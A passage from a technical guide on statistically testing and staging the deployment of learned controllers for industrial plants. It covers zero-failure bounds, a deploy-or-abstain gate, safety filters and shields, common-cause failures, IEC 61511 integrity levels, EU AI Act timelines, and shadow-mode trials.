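Brandner and Lucia's learned recipes broke no limits in 50 simulated batches, but by this formula, up to 5.8% of batches could still break one. Larger tests can take a long time. Simulating 2,995 days on DeepMind's cooling simulator would take one computer about 100 days.

If one of the n runs fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% then takes about 4,740 runs instead of 2,995.

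The formula assumes that every run has the same probability of failure, as *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) explains. A hot day is riskier than a cold one, but the assumption still holds if the tester makes a new draw from the whole stress distribution to set the weather for each run, because every run has the same chance of failing before its weather is drawn.

The 95% is the probability that the test rejects a policy that fails in 1% of runs, not the probability that a policy that passes is good. Suppose a team has trained 100 policies, of which 10 never fail and 90 fail in 1% of runs. After 299 runs each, all 10 good policies pass, and so do about 4.5 of the bad ones, so nearly a third of the policies that pass are bad. How far engineers can trust a pass therefore also depends on how many of the policies they submit are bad.

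### When the bound does not hold

Runs may depend on each other. An engineer might simulate 3,000 days by using 30 recorded days of weather 100 times each, with new sensor noise every time. If the weather largely determines whether the controller fails, the evidence is closer to 30 independent runs than to 3,000, and the bound is closer to 9.5% than to 0.1%. Cutting one long simulation into short pieces causes the same problem.

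Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list reasons why software failures cluster, such as conditions lingering in a region where the software fails or a first failure corrupting its internal state. They also found scenarios in which a perfect test record justifies less confidence than a record with some failures. A plausible reason is that a few isolated failures provide evidence against clustering that a perfect record does not. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, add that even small departures from independence can matter significantly.

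The bound also does not hold when engineers test many policies and keep the best. A policy that fails in 1% of runs has a 5% chance of passing 299 runs. Among 50 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is 92% if their results are independent. The engineers can run a fresh test on the policy they choose, or make the original test stricter by dividing the allowed 5% chance of passing by 50, which raises the number of runs from 299 to 688. In one of Uesato and colleagues' experiments, 36 of 50 humanoid policies never failed in random testing, so the researchers could not use those results to rank them. With guided search, they picked a policy that was more than three times as reliable as the choice from random testing.

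Retraining after a failure has a similar effect. If the engineers then repeat the same runs, the policy may pass because it has learned those cases. New runs avoid this, but each further attempt is still another chance for an inadequate policy to pass by luck. If the failure rate stays at 1% despite retraining, each version has a 5% chance of passing 299 new runs. After 14 versions, at least one is more likely than not to have passed.

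A more cautious approach is to keep the failure in the count and assume that the fix changed nothing. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% would then take about 4,740 runs of the reactor's policy in total, with no second failure. The engineers still have to choose this plan before the test begins. If they would have accepted 2,995 perfect runs and extend the test only because one failed, a policy that fails in exactly 0.1% of runs passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

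Even a correctly run test can pass a controller that fails too often if the stress distribution is wrong. In the earlier weather example, independent draws produced warm water and high load together on 0.25% of days, while the real plant had both on 2.5% of days. Suppose the controller fails on one in ten of the days with both conditions and on no others. It then fails on 0.025% of simulated days, so it has a 47% chance of passing all 2,995 runs. On the plant it would fail on 0.25% of days, two and a half times the rate the test was supposed to rule out.

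### A gate that can deploy, reject or abstain

*DEPLOY-RL*, from the 2026 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), combines a search for failures with a statistical rule for deciding whether to use a trained policy. It tests the method on the Tennessee Eastman process and on a simulated paper machine, which must keep the paper's weight within 2% of its target and the moisture within 1.5%.

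The stress factors for the paper machine were sensor noise, delay and drift. For the chemical plant they were its 21 ready-made disturbances, noise and sticking valves. The stress distribution was 70% ordinary conditions and 30% stressful ones. Each simulated run received a score:

score = 1 − (0.5 × violation rate + 0.3 × tail risk + 0.2 × recovery time / run length).

The tail risk is a conditional value at risk. A run fails if its score is below 0.8, and a policy counts as unsafe if more than 5% of its runs fail.

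The search starts with 50 runs. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score for untried conditions and how uncertain each prediction is. The next run uses the conditions with the highest value of

−|predicted score − 0.8| + β · uncertainty + γ · likelihood.

The first term favours conditions near the boundary between passing and failing, the second favours those where the model's predictions are uncertain, and the third favours those common in the stress distribution. As the search proceeds, the weight γ rises from 0.5 towards 2, which moves the focus from broad exploration to the conditions that matter most for the decision. The search needed about 152 runs per policy, compared with 185 for a similar method without the third term and 280 to 320 for two other methods.

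A neural network, trained on 200 other policies, then turns the search results into an estimated risk r. Because this estimate may be too low, the researchers calibrated it on about 500 further policies, which they trained with 18 combinations of settings and 28 random seeds. They ran each of these policies in fresh scenarios from the stress distribution and set y to 1 if it was unsafe and 0 if it was safe. The network's shortfall for a policy is

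s = max(0, y − r).

The correction q is roughly the value that 90% of the shortfalls do not exceed. The decision for a new policy is then:

- deploy if r + q is at most 0.05
- reject if r is above 0.05
- abstain otherwise, and leave the plant under conventional control.

The researchers measured the *false-go rate*, the share of approved policies that were unsafe, and the *coverage*, the share of policies that received a definite decision. These are averages over the two plants:

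| Method | False-go rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of tests with a fixed rule | 13.0% | 77.0% |
| Adaptive stress testing with a gate | 9.2% | 81.4% |
| Several neural networks with a gate | 8.6% | 79.8% |
| The new method | 4.4% | 88.6% |

Abstention mattered most. Without it, the false-go rate rose to 16.4%, compared with 12.0% without the active search and 8.2% without the likelihood term.

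The new method's advantage over its best rival, the search without the likelihood term, depends on coverage. When the researchers adjusted every method to 85% coverage, the new method had a false-go rate of 4.8% and the rival had 7.2%. This is a reduction of a third, compared with half in the main comparison. Coverage counts rejections as well as approvals, so a gate that rejected every policy would have 100% coverage. The new method's 88.6% coverage therefore does not show how many policies it approved.

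The false-go rate, the share of approvals that were wrong, rose as real conditions diverged from the assumed ones, to 7.2% with a 10% mismatch and 19.4% with a 30% mismatch. Regular recalibration reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%, but on a real plant this requires up-to-date evidence of how conditions have changed.

### What an approval is worth

An approved policy may still fail often. One run on the paper machine lasts eight hours, so a year of continuous operation equals 1,095 runs. If the stress distribution matches the plant, a policy that fails in 5% of runs counts as safe but fails about 55 times a year. That many failures may be tolerable if the paper is only slightly too moist each time, but not if a reactor reaches its trip point.

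The guarantee is also weaker than the measured false-go rate of 4.4% might suggest. *DEPLOY-RL* proves that a policy has at most a 10% chance of being both unsafe and approved. If the gate examined 100 policies and approved 20, of which 10 were unsafe, the bound would hold even though half of the approvals were wrong. The false-go rate is more useful because it is the share of approvals that are wrong, but it is an experimental result that the proof does not cover.

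The proof requires the new policy to come from the same population as the calibration policies. The paper lists selection bias as a violation of this assumption. Engineers usually train many policies and submit the one with the best results, so the submitted policy is rarely typical.

The correction q can also give odd results. A safe calibration policy has a shortfall of zero, and an unsafe one has a shortfall of 1 − r. If fewer than 10% of the calibration policies are unsafe, q is zero and the gate never abstains. The 10% bound would then hold even if the gate approved every policy. If more are unsafe, the gate cannot approve any policy unless q is at most 0.05, which requires about 90% of the calibration policies to be either safe or unsafe with an estimated risk of at least 95%.

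A much simpler test would be a useful baseline. An engineer runs the policy on 153 random draws from the stress distribution and approves it if at most three fail. By the binomial formula, a policy that fails in more than 5% of cases passes this test less than 5% of the time. The test takes almost the same number of runs as the new method's search and does not require 500 other policies. However, it rejects many acceptable policies. A policy with a 1% failure rate would pass about 93% of the time, but one with a 3% rate would pass only about a third of the time. The search also shows more clearly than random runs where failures begin.

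Another problem is that good results on one term of the score can make up for bad results on another. If tail risk and recovery time are close to zero, a run can violate a limit for almost 40% of its length and still score above 0.8. Many shallow violations with quick recoveries could produce this result.

A short, severe violation can pass too. Controller B in the earlier comparison was above 95 °C for 1% of the day and reached 103 °C. Suppose the tail risk is the average excess over the worst 5% of the day, with 5 °C counting as 1. The average excess is 0.8 °C, so the tail risk is 0.16 and the score is

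1 − (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.01) = 0.945.

Controller B passes comfortably, although the liquid was above the trip point for 5.4 minutes. When the researchers changed the weights by 20%, the false-go rate moved by only 1.2 percentage points. But that rate uses the same kind of score to define failure, so it cannot show whether the score is a good measure of safety. A hard limit needs its own pass mark, so that good results elsewhere cannot offset a failure.

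### A test protocol fixed in advance

Engineers should write down the runs and pass marks before the final test, while they do not yet know which choices would help their policy. European law will require something similar for high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers will have to test these systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity as high-risk.

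The rules for this group apply from 2 December 2027, and most of the supporting technical standards were still in development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. A controller that only saves energy may not count as a safety component. Article 9 sets no numerical thresholds, so engineers have to choose and justify their own.

For the invented reactor, with each run lasting one simulated day, the pass marks might be:

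| Test | Runs | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Trip point, 100 °C | 2,995 random days | no run reaches it |
| Operating limit, 95 °C, with its allowance | the same days | at most 20 runs fail |
| Valve movement and water flow | the same days | no violation |
| Hot weather at full load | 299 further random days of this kind | no run reaches 100 °C |
| Comparison with the PID controller | all the days above | no more failed runs than the PID controller |

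Meeting the first mark shows with 95% confidence that the controller reaches the trip point on at most 0.1% of days, and meeting the second shows with the same confidence that it breaks the operating limit on at most 1% of days. The fourth mark is needed because hot days at full load are so rare that the main sample may contain only a few.

The work then proceeds in this order:

1. The engineers search for failures while they can still change the policy. They retrain it as often as they like, using runs that will not be part of the final test.
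2. They freeze the policy, the simulator, the constraint checks and the stress distribution, and record the version of each.
3. Someone who did not train the policy chooses new random seeds, which determine the weather, noise and starting states.
4. The learned controller and the PID controller each run once from the same starts and under the same conditions.
5. The engineers apply the pass marks as written and report every run, including any that crashed.

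If the simulator crashes during a run, the safest choice is to count that run as a failure, because the simulator may well crash in the extreme conditions where the controller is about to fail. If a software fault caused the crash, the engineers should fix it and repeat the whole test with new seeds.

Engineers can check whether the pass marks are realistic by running the reactor's PID controller on a separate set of days before they fix the marks. In the experiments with the new gate, conventional controllers also failed often, with false-go rates of 22.3% for PID and 11.2% for robust model predictive control. If the PID controller reaches the trip point on several of the separate days, the plant may lack cooling capacity, and its maximum load on hot days may have to come down whichever controller runs it. The PID results also matter because the PID controller will often be the fallback.

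The comparison depends only on the days when one controller breaks the operating limit and the other does not. Suppose the learned controller alone breaks it on 4 days, and the PID controller alone on 15. If the two were equally likely to be the one that fails on such a day, a split at least this favourable to the learned controller would occur by chance about 1% of the time. The engineers should still examine the 4 days when only the learned controller failed, because those days may reveal a kind of failure that operators have never had to handle. During development, the engineers can also use a differential search to look for more days like these.

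The protocol should also allow a result between pass and fail, as abstention does in the gate. For example, the learned controller might pass on all ordinary days but fail in hot weather at full load. If the protocol already defines a restriction by temperature, the engineers could approve the learned controller for cooler days and use the PID controller on hot ones. A temperature cut-off chosen after seeing the results needs a new test, because it could exclude only the failures that happened to occur.

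Finally, the protocol should state how many attempts the engineers may make. If they may make three, they can divide the 5% chance of passing a bad policy equally among the attempts. Each attempt then needs 4,093 new days without reaching the trip point, instead of 2,995. The final report should include the failed attempts.

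## Testing the safety layers around the controller

On most plants, a learned controller's actions pass through safety layers before they reach the equipment. On the invented reactor, software first limits each valve movement, and a safety filter then checks the action against a model. If the policy or the filter fails, the PID controller takes over. If the liquid still gets too hot, an alarm alerts the operators, and at 100 °C the trip stops the feed.

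Engineers have to test these layers both with the policy and without it. A good filter can make a bad policy look safe, and only testing the two separately reveals this. Engineers still need a combined test to find single faults, such as a drifting thermometer, that can disable several layers at once.

### Action limits and masks

The simplest layer is a few lines of code that keep every action within fixed bounds. On the reactor, it keeps the valve between 0 and 100% open and limits each move to 10 percentage points. Engineers can test it without a simulator by sending it an opening of 140%, a negative opening, or the special value "not a number", which a neural network can output after a numerical error. This value does not count as greater than 100, so a check that only looks for openings above 100% will let it through.

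Action limits do not keep the process within its own limits. A policy limited to 10 points per action can still take a valve from 45% open to fully shut in 50 seconds. The movement limit can also weaken a correction. If the safety filter commands the valve to open by 25 points and the limit cuts this to 10, the reactor gets less cooling than the filter calculated. The filter should therefore account for the movement limit, and the test should record the command that finally reaches the valve.

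When a policy chooses from a list, such as which pumps to run, a *mask* can remove unsafe options first. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes software that calculates masks from a model with a finite number of states. The risk of an action is the probability of reaching an unsafe state after it, even if the safest possible actions follow. In one of the paper's examples, the mask allows an action only if this risk is at most 5% over 15 steps. The software can also let the policy choose first and replace the chosen action if it is too risky.

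If every action is above the threshold, the mask allows the least risky ones, however risky they are, so the test log should record each time this happens. The threshold also applies to each decision separately, so risk can accumulate over several decisions. Ten successive actions that each add a fresh 4% risk give a total risk of about 34%.

### The barrier condition

For continuous actions such as valve positions, many safety filters use a *control barrier function*. This is a number h that is positive inside the limit and negative outside it. For the reactor's operating limit, the simplest choice is

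h = 95 °C − T.

The condition that Kushwaha and Biron use for each step is

h_{k+1} ≥ (1 − η) · h_k,

with η above 0 and at most 1. The distance to the limit may shrink by at most the fraction η in one step, so if h starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative. The filter has to predict h_{k+1} with a model, and it adds a margin ρ for the model's error:

predicted h_{k+1} ≥ (1 − η) · h_k + ρ.

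Of all the actions that satisfy this, the filter selects the one closest to the policy's proposal.

Suppose the liquid is at 94.5 °C, so h is 0.5 °C, and η is 0.1. The next h must be at least 0.45 °C, so the liquid may warm by at most 0.05 °C in the next 10 seconds. The filter's model is

T_{k+1} = T_k + 0.1 − 0.002 · u,

where u is the valve opening in percent. The policy proposes 20%, which would warm the liquid by 0.06 °C. The smallest opening that meets the condition without a margin is 25%, so the filter sends 25% to the valve.

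With a margin of 0.02 °C, the liquid may warm by only 0.03 °C, which requires a valve opening of 35%. If the valve is at 22% and can move only 10 points, it can reach only 32%. The filter then violates its condition by the smallest possible amount, called *slack*. The guarantee does not cover steps with slack, so engineers should count them separately.

This example leaves out the two-minute delay in the reactor's cooling. With the delay, no valve position affects the next temperature at all. A better barrier uses the lowest peak that a controller can still achieve, from the formula for recoverable states:

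h = 95 − (T + r · τ + r²/(2b)).

When the temperature is 91 °C and rising by 1 °C a minute, the new h is 1 °C and the simple one is 4 °C, so a filter that uses the new h would start to add cooling much earlier.

### Why calibrated margins fail

Kushwaha and Biron studied filters with learned models on simulated drones, robots and a cart that balances a pole. They fitted a model to data collected with one policy and chose the margin ρ to cover 95% of the model's errors on held-out data. They then checked the same margin against the model's errors under newly trained policies. In one drone task, it typically covered 31% of these errors, and for the worst policy on any drone task it covered 3%.

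The cause is the same as for simulators fitted to records made under a good PID controller. Only about 3% of the variation in the first policy's actions came from added noise, and the rest came from the state. For one of a drone's four motors, the model predicted that more thrust would push the drone down.

Larger margins did not solve the problem. Margins recalculated from a new policy's data were 5 to 13 times as large and used up much of the correction the motors could provide in one step. Adding far more noise to the first policy's actions worked better, raising typical coverage on the drone tasks to between 88 and 96%. Deliberate valve moves serve the same purpose on a plant, but engineers should still remeasure the model's errors with the new policy in control.

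Even with better models, Kushwaha and Biron tested each margin rather than treating it as proof of safety. They froze each policy and its filter, tried several margins in a fixed order, and accepted a margin if at most 8 of 300 new runs were unsafe. This limits the risk of an unsafe run to 5% with 95% confidence. Of 80 policies trained with a filter, 68 passed, and none of those was unsafe in more than 4% of 200 further runs. A plant could use the same procedure with a much stricter limit, but would have to repeat it after any change to the policy or the filter.

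The researchers also disturbed the actions before they reached the simulated machine. On the drone tasks, neither a one-step delay nor a small constant error caused the main filtered policies to break a limit that the filter protected. On the cart, the delay led to violations in at least 93% of runs. Making the drone 5% heavier led to violations in every run of the three-dimensional tasks. Replacing the learned model with the simulator's own physical equations barely changed these results, so a better learned model would not have prevented the failures. The researchers did not disturb the sensors, so the good results with a constant error in the actions do not extend to sensor errors such as a drifting thermometer.

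### Recovery shields

A filter that checks only one step ahead can miss a danger that takes several steps to avoid. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) uses a shield that predicts, over a longer horizon, what would happen if the policy acted once and a simple backup controller then took over. The shield allows the action only if the predicted states, with an allowance for uncertainty, stay within the limits and end in a region where the backup controller can hold the system indefinitely. Otherwise the backup controller acts immediately.

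By the end of training, the shielded controllers broke no limits on any of ten simulated tasks. They broke some limits earlier, while the model was still inaccurate. The method requires a backup controller with a known safe region and assumes that engineers know the size of the sensor noise and that the model estimates its own uncertainty well. Sensor drift would violate these assumptions.

The theoretical guarantee is weaker than the test results. If the shield allows a failure probability of ε at each step, it guarantees safety over N steps with a probability of at least

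1 − N · ε.

Goodall used an ε of one in 100,000 for most tasks. With the reactor's 8,640 readings a day, that guarantees only a 91% chance of a day without failure. Guaranteeing failure on at most 0.1% of days would need an ε of about one in 8.6 million. Computing time can also be a problem. In one timing test, looking 100 steps ahead took 6.5 of the 10 seconds between the reactor's readings.

On the most complex task, a hopping robot, the shield replaced the policy's action at every step, so the perfect safety score is evidence only about the backup controller. The robot received the full bonus for staying upright and nothing for moving forward.

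### A safety gate on a distillation column

Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, tested a similar safeguard on a simulated distillation column. The supervisor was a language model that had not been trained for this column by reinforcement learning. Every five minutes it proposed purity targets for the two products, and a model predictive controller steered the column toward them. Before each change, a gate copied the simulated column, ran the copy for 30 minutes with the proposed targets, and checked nine limits. If the copy broke a limit, the gate kept the last targets it had accepted.

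The gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals:

| Effect of the block | Number |
|---|---|
| Replaced other targets with the specified ones | 318 |
| Replaced the specified targets with themselves | 221 |
| Ended the run, because the gate had not yet accepted any targets | 51 |

The gate was useful in the first group, but 534 of the blocks overall involved a single limit. The target purity of the top product was 99%, which was also its upper limit. The column often settled slightly above this target, sometimes by only 0.004 percentage points, and the gate treated this as a violation. At one operating point, the gate rejected the specified targets at the first decision in all 50 runs. Engineers can avoid this by leaving a gap between each target and its limit that is larger than the controller's normal overshoot.

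In three of the five scenarios at the column's normal operating point, the gate blocked 11 of the language model's 12 proposals in every run. The model no longer had any influence, so all ten runs of each of these scenarios had exactly the same control error. Purity was good, but anyone who looked only at the purity results would have wrongly credited the language model.

The gate also failed to stop a slow drift. After a 20% increase in feed, the language model sometimes set its new target to the disturbed column's falling purity. At one operating point, the gate reduced the median control error from 6.40 to 0.49. But it had already accepted the first small changes, because each was harmless over 30 minutes, so its fallback targets had drifted too. None of the runs that Rosenthal checked returned to the specification within the hour. Adding one instruction to the language model's prompt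 reduced the number of runs that drifted at this operating point from six of ten to none.

The test favored the gate by giving it the column's true state and an exact copy of the simulator. Engineers should give a filter ordinary sensor readings and a model that differs from the simulator. On the reactor, for example, the filter's model could have a clean jacket while the simulated jacket is fouled.

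### Testing the policy and its filter separately

A policy may be dangerous even if its safety filter rarely intervenes. On a pole-balancing task, Kushwaha and Biron's filter changed only 1.8% of actions. In their follow-up runs, no run was unsafe with the filter at its normal setting, but 29.5% were unsafe with it switched off. Counting interventions is necessary, but it doesn't show how the policy behaves on its own, which requires running it with the filter off.

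A full set of tests for the reactor might be:

| Test | What engineers run | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | the learned controller without the filter | violations that the filter was preventing |
| Filter alone | a script that keeps shutting the cooling valve | a filter that works only with a good policy |
| Fallback alone | the PID controller, from saved takeover states | takeovers that come too late |
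| All layers | the complete system | layers that work against each other |
| All layers with a shared fault | the complete system with a drifting thermometer or wrong model | layers that fail together |

For each run, the log should contain the proposed action, the action after each layer, and the reason for any change. Engineers can then report the share of actions that the filter changed, the largest change, the longest unbroken series of changes, and the number of steps with slack. Suppose the filter changes 1% of the reactor's actions, or about 86 a day. Small, scattered corrections may be harmless, but if the changes form one block of 14 minutes, the policy probably proposed actions that would have overheated the reactor.

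Engineers can also train the policy to depend less on the filter. Kushwaha and Biron subtracted a penalty from the reward each time the filter corrected the policy. With the filter off, the policies trained this way with their main algorithm were unsafe in an average of at most 2.1% of runs on every drone task. The penalty did not have this effect on the cart, so engineers still need to test the policy without the filter.

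### Fallback, alarms and operators

The fallback controller must take over when the filter finds no safe action, when a reading is missing, and when the policy's program stops. The program cannot report its own crash, so the control system needs a *watchdog*, a timer that switches to the PID controller if no new action arrives within, say, 30 seconds. Engineers can test the watchdog by stopping the program, freezing its output and disconnecting the network, including while the reactor is already warming.

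The takeover temperature matters as much as the switch. If the takeover happens at 95 °C while the liquid is warming by 1 °C a minute, a two-minute delay leads to a peak of at least 95 + 2 + 1 = 98 °C. This is below the trip point, but the PID controller may not apply full cooling immediately, so the test should run the real fallback instead of relying on the formula.

Operators respond more slowly. Suppose the alarm sounds at 94 °C and an operator takes five minutes to find the cause and open the valve fully. Including the cooling delay, the temperature rises for seven minutes before the extra cooling begins to slow it. At 0.5 °C a minute, the reactor peaks at 97.75 °C. At 1 °C a minute, it would reach 102 °C, so the trip acts first. The alarm therefore helps only against slow faults. The simulated operator's response time should vary between runs, and in some runs the operator should not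 respond at all.

If each of the filter's 86 daily interventions raised an alarm, the operators would get one about every 17 minutes and would soon start to ignore them. It is better to log single interventions and raise an alarm only when the filter intervenes for several minutes.

### Faults that disable several layers

Suppose the policy, the filter, the fallback and the alarm all use one thermometer, which reads 2 °C low.

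| Layer | Intended temperature | True temperature when it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's target | 90 °C | 92 °C |
| Alarm | 94 °C | 96 °C |
| Fallback takes over | 95 °C | 97 °C |
| Trip, with its own thermometer | 100 °C | 100 °C |

The filter also overestimates the distance to the limit by 2 °C. If the fallback takes over when the true temperature is 97 °C and the liquid is warming by 1 °C a minute, the temperature peaks at 100 °C and the trip stops the feed. Four layers fail because of one sensor, and the trip works only because it uses a separate sensor.

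Even separate thermometers can fail for the same reason, such as a faulty calibration. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. If each of two thermometers is faulty with probability q, and a share β of those faults affects both, then

probability that both are faulty ≈ q² + β · q.

If two safety layers are each faulty 1% of the time (q) and their faults are independent, both are faulty at once 0.01% of the time. If 10% of faults have a common cause that disables both layers (β), both are faulty 0.11% of the time, eleven times as often.

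Layers can also share a computer, a power supply, a model or the people who maintain them. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group for functional safety, warns that when one supplier provides both the control and the shutdown system, the same team may engineer, modify and maintain them. It recommends separate documentation, teams and procedures. Similarly, if one engineer uses one simulator to train the policy, build the filter and test both, the policy, filter and tests will all miss any side reaction that the simulator omits. For each shared component, engineers should inject the same fault into every layer that depends on it and run the complete system.

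### Integrity levels and the credit for ordinary control

The general standard for safety systems is IEC 61508, and IEC 61511 applies it to the process industries. They rate a safety function by its average probability of failing when the plant needs it:

| Safety integrity level (SIL) | Probability of failure on demand | Reduces risk by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
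| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

These bands apply when the plant needs the function no more than once a year. With the earlier controller C, the reactor would trip about 18 times a year, so under the standards the trip would be assessed by its dangerous failures per hour instead. A policy that causes frequent trips can therefore undermine the safety case without affecting the trip itself.

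A learned controller that adjusts the valve is part of what IEC 61511 calls the *basic process control system*. Clause 9.3 of the standard covers the use of such systems as protection layers, and clause 9.4 covers common-cause failures. Kenexis, a process-safety consultancy, explains in a podcast that engineers may not claim that an ordinary control system reduces risk by more than a factor of 10. In any one accident scenario, they may count the control system at most twice, including as the cause, and they may count it twice only if the two parts are independent. ENEOS similarly never relies on the AI as the only barrier on its distillation column.

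Suppose the reactor's learned controller has passed its 2,995 simulated days, so engineers assume that it heats the liquid to the trip point on at most 0.1% of days, or 0.365 times a year. The company accepts a runaway reaction no more than once in 10,000 years. The other layers must then reduce the risk by a factor of

0.365 / 0.0001 = 3,650.

If the PID fallback is independent of the policy and is credited with the full 10-fold risk reduction, the trip has to provide the remaining factor of 365, which is SIL 2. A fallback that shares the policy's thermometer gets no credit, so the trip has to provide the entire factor of 3,650, which is SIL 3 and much harder to achieve.

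Simulation can support the 0.365 in this calculation, but that figure covers only the policy's decisions, so engineers have to add the rate at which valves, computers and sensors fail. IEC 61511 also does not allow them to assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. For the reactor, about 12,500 perfect simulated days would support that rate, and simulating more would not let engineers assume a lower one. According to Kenexis, if engineers claim a lower rate for a control loop, it becomes a SIL 1 safety controller and has to meet the requirements for safety systems. The evidence for the trip comes mainly from hardware failure data and regular tests of the real equipment.

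### AI standards, European law and government guidance

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers AI used inside a safety function, AI used to design one, and conventional safety functions for AI-controlled equipment. The reactor belongs in the last group because it has a learned controller and a conventional trip. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods but does not set pass criteria for simulated tests.

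TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, is meant to go further, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The comment period for the draft of the examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026. Until the series is final, engineers can use TR 5469 to structure their argument, but they still have to justify the number of runs and the pass marks themselves.

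The European AI Act's rules for critical infrastructure were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the changes are now in force. For AI safety components in products that EU product law already covers, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to DLA Piper. As of December 2026, a heating network or water works does not yet have to meet these requirements.

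It is also uncertain which controllers the rules will cover. Recital 55 of the original Act describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not necessary for it to function. This description might cover a learned safety filter around a policy that runs a heating network's pumps, but not the policy itself, so operators should decide separately whether each layer is covered. A simulated test can meet the Act's requirement for thresholds set in advance, but the Act does not specify how accurate the simulator must be.

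Government guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment, is voluntary. The main document is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies published in December 2025. It recommends that operators keep people in charge of AI systems and make sure the plant stays safe if the AI fails. It doesn't specify a number of simulated runs. Engineers could get direct evidence on the second point by stopping the policy's program and checking that the fallback takes over.

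## Moving from simulation to the plant in stages

A learned controller that has passed every simulated test has still never moved a real valve. Engineers therefore hand over the plant in stages, so that errors in the simulator or the software come to light while a PID controller or an operator can still prevent harm. For the invented reactor, the plan might be:

| Stage | What sets the real valve | New evidence | Condition for moving on |
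|---|---|---|---|
| Real control hardware, simulated reactor | nothing, as the valve is disconnected | timing, units and switchovers | two weeks with every planned fault handled correctly |
| Shadow mode | the PID controller | the policy's response to real readings | 30 days, with every large disagreement with the PID controller explained |
| Advice | an operator | results of the proposals that operators accept | three months, with every rejected proposal examined |
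| Limited control | the policy, within 5 percentage points of the PID controller's choice | the plant's response to the policy | 30 days with at most one failed day |
| Full operation | the policy, within its tested limits | rare conditions | no end, but regular reviews and new tests after changes |

Engineers should set these conditions in advance, as they do the pass marks for the simulated test. They also need to update the plant's ordinary hazard review. *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency, explains how AI assessment relates to established methods such as HAZOP, a structured search for dangerous deviations in each part of a plant.

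### Real control hardware, simulated plant

In the first stage, the policy runs on the computer it will use at the plant and exchanges signals with the real control system, while a simulator replaces the reactor. Engineers call this *hardware-in-the-loop* testing and use it mainly to find faults in the connections.

For example, an electrical valve signal usually runs from 4 to 20 milliamps, so a 45% opening is 11.2 milliamps. If the receiving end is set up for 0 to 20 milliamps, it reads the same signal as 56%. Google and Trane, a building-equipment company, found a similar fault when they prepared a learned controller for two cooling plants. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* reports that some sensors used different units from the constants in the constraint definitions.

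Engineers should also deliberately break the connection between the controller and the plant, both for a few seconds and for several hours. *Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller* (Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-month trial in an office near Zurich, where the connection failed for more than 2.5 hours on several days. The learned controller had to send a signal that alternated between true and false every 30 seconds. If the signal stopped, the building returned to its default controller.

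The hardware runs in real time, so two weeks of testing cover only 14 simulated days. That is enough to try every switchover many times, but far too little to estimate a failure rate.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the policy receives live readings and computes actions, but the control system logs the actions without applying them. This is the policy's first exposure to the plant's real noise, drift and missing data. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a similar start for buildings, in which a digital twin first only monitors the plant and later suggests setpoints for the existing control loops.

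Because the PID controller still runs the reactor, this stage doesn't test how the policy responds to the results of its own actions. Suppose the PID controller holds the valve at 45% and the liquid stays at 90 °C, while the policy proposes 38% at every reading. If the policy had been in control, it might have let the reactor overheat, or it might have opened the valve further as soon as the liquid warmed. Engineers can't tell from the log which would have happened. They can load the recorded state into the simulator and let the policy run from there, but the accuracy of the result then depends on the simulator.

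During this stage, the input of a policy with memory should contain the valve's real positions, not the policy's own unused proposals.

Accurate predictions in shadow mode can also be misleading. Google's controller predicted energy use and constraint violations for up to 100,000 possible actions, then chose among the acceptable ones. An early model predicted the old records well, but its predictions hardly depended on the actions because the old rules had rarely varied them.

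The team found the fault by changing one action at a time. For example, they moved a chiller's temperature setpoint by 0.5 °F (about 0.3 °C) and compared the predicted change in energy use with the change they expected from plant data and expert knowledge. They collected a few dozen such relationships and combined the errors into one score, which became the main criterion for deploying a new model. Engineers can run this check before the policy controls anything.

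### Six months of advice on a butadiene column

ENEOS Materials uses a learned controller on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers had not managed this, so the learned controller replaced manual adjustments rather than a working automatic controller.

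Yokogawa trained the policy on a simulator. According to a reliability record published by FDMA, the engineers then tested it on a year of plant data and restricted its output to the safe operating range. On past data, they checked whether the control was stable and what the policy did when problems had occurred; on live data, they also checked whether the product would meet its specification and whether experienced operators were satisfied with the instructions (Yokogawa, 2022). Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that they went back to training if they could not explain the policy's behaviour or its energy benefit was unclear.

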